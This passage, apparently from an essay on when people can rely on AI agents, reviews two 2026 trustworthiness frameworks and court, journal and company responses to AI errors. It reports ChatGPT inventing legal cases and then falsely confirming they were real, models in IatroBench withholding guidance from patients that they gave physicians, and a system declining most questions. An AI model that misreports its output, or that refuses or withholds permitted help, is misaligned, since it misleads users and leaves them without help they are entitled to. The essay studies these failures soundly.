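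Unlike the other rules, vouching gives a firm a reason to find out how common false register checks are, because it has promised to pay for them. The promise is informative only if the firm can measure the errors and would suffer from them. A vague assurance that an agent is "enterprise-grade" meets neither condition. Even a conscientious firm could vouch only for average accuracy in the case of the founding year, since nobody can trace that particular date to its source.

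The three statements call for different treatment. A good record on similar documents could justify believing the statement about the loss. The claim about the register needs the log or a firm's guarantee. The manager would do best to treat 1987 as unconfirmed, and she might reasonably treat the accountant's unsupported recollection the same way.

### What two frameworks demand of an agent

Two proposals from 2026 try to set out what people should require of an AI system before relying on it. In March, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind listed competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors" as requirements. To show competence, a system would have to pass tests supervised by experts and meet an agreed threshold for each field before wide use. It should also be able to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation, and to update related beliefs when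 one fact changes. For example, if it learns that there is a new pope, it should reconsider what it writes about the Catholic Church's views.

Falsifiability requires that an agent be able to show which tools it used, how it vetted its sources, how it weighed conflicting evidence and what would overturn its conclusion. The agent should also show virtues including truthfulness, honesty about the limits of its knowledge and a readiness to revise its views. Marchal and colleagues judge these virtues by behaviour, so an agent doesn't need a conscience to meet the standard.

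An agent that can only partly audit itself could do much of this for the loss and the register, if the software supplies the page number and the log. It couldn't do so for a founding year it recalled, so it would have to look the year up or mark it as recalled without a source.

They also propose digital credentials that identify an agent's owner, its model version and the person who authorised its work. With these, the manager would know whom to complain to and would notice when a new version had made her record of the old one obsolete. But the paper acknowledges that such records could also expose people to surveillance.

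*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, August 2026) sets conditions for a particular person to rely on a particular output in high-stakes work. It requires humility, access and resistance to epistemic injustice, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another.

Humility means the system warns the user of its limits, explains what to do about them, and keeps doing both when the user asks for confirmation. By this standard, ChatGPT failed the Avianca lawyers twice, first when it presented the invented cases without a warning and again when it wrongly confirmed that they were real.

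Access means that users can match each claim to its evidence, see why the system chose its sources and challenge the result. Citations alone don't provide this access. Karnatak and colleagues cite a test in which Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI research tool and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated in response to between 17% and 33% of legal queries. Some responses cited real cases that didn't support the claim, which a lawyer might not notice without working out which parts of a ruling are binding.

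The last condition is that a system shouldn't discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. In a test called IatroBench, models gave more complete guidance when a question appeared to come from a physician than when a patient described the same medical facts. For example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient got a generic referral. Similarly, an agent could fully warn the accountant about Harlow's debts but tell the manager only to consult a professional.

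The humility condition is hard for current models to meet. Karnatak and colleagues want warnings that distinguish one output from another, and models can provide these only to a degree because they can only partly tell when they are guessing. Labeling everything a model recalls "unverified" would not be enough, since the framework doesn't count generic disclaimers as humility. How well the warnings must distinguish between outputs depends on the context, and the framework gives no numerical threshold.

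Frequent warnings can also backfire. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a system that answers from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the system declined 40–70% of questions, and users decided that it wasn't very capable. After the collection grew to more than 4,000, the system declined fewer than 10%, and users began to take a refusal to mean that the evidence was missing.

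The three conditions are probably not all necessary. A doctor would have been wise to listen to the nurses in the newborn unit even before they could explain how they detected infections. Access seems to matter most when the listener has no good record of the source's past performance.

### Courts, journals and companies

Courts have dealt with invented citations mainly by applying an old rule to the person who signs the filing. In US federal courts, a lawyer who submits a document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have a proper basis. In 2023, the judge in the Avianca case fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to the real judges to whom ChatGPT had attributed false opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Karnatak and colleagues recount that he also penalized the lawyers for continuing to defend the cases after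 others had questioned them. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking a lawyer owes depends on the tool and the task, so a tool's measured record of accuracy could reduce it.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, ruled out chatbots as authors in 2023. It reasoned, much as Sparrow and Flenady do in their second premise, that an author has to be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work, and a chatbot can't be. The human authors are responsible for everything they submit, including anything an AI system helped write. But the misquotations in medical papers show that authors can be responsible for their work and still be careless.

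Attempts to hold companies liable have had mixed results. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part less than another. In effect, it treated the airline as having vouched for the chatbot by putting it there.

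The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation over ChatGPT's false claim to a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon found that the claim was false and never published it. In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact.

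Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and neither involved an agent working alone for hours. But they suggest that the manager should read an agent's terms of use. A warning that its reports may be wrong could make it harder for her to recover the deposit. It also suggests that the company isn't vouching for the line about the register, so if she wants someone to answer for that line, she will have to get the promise in writing or ask the accountant to check and sign.
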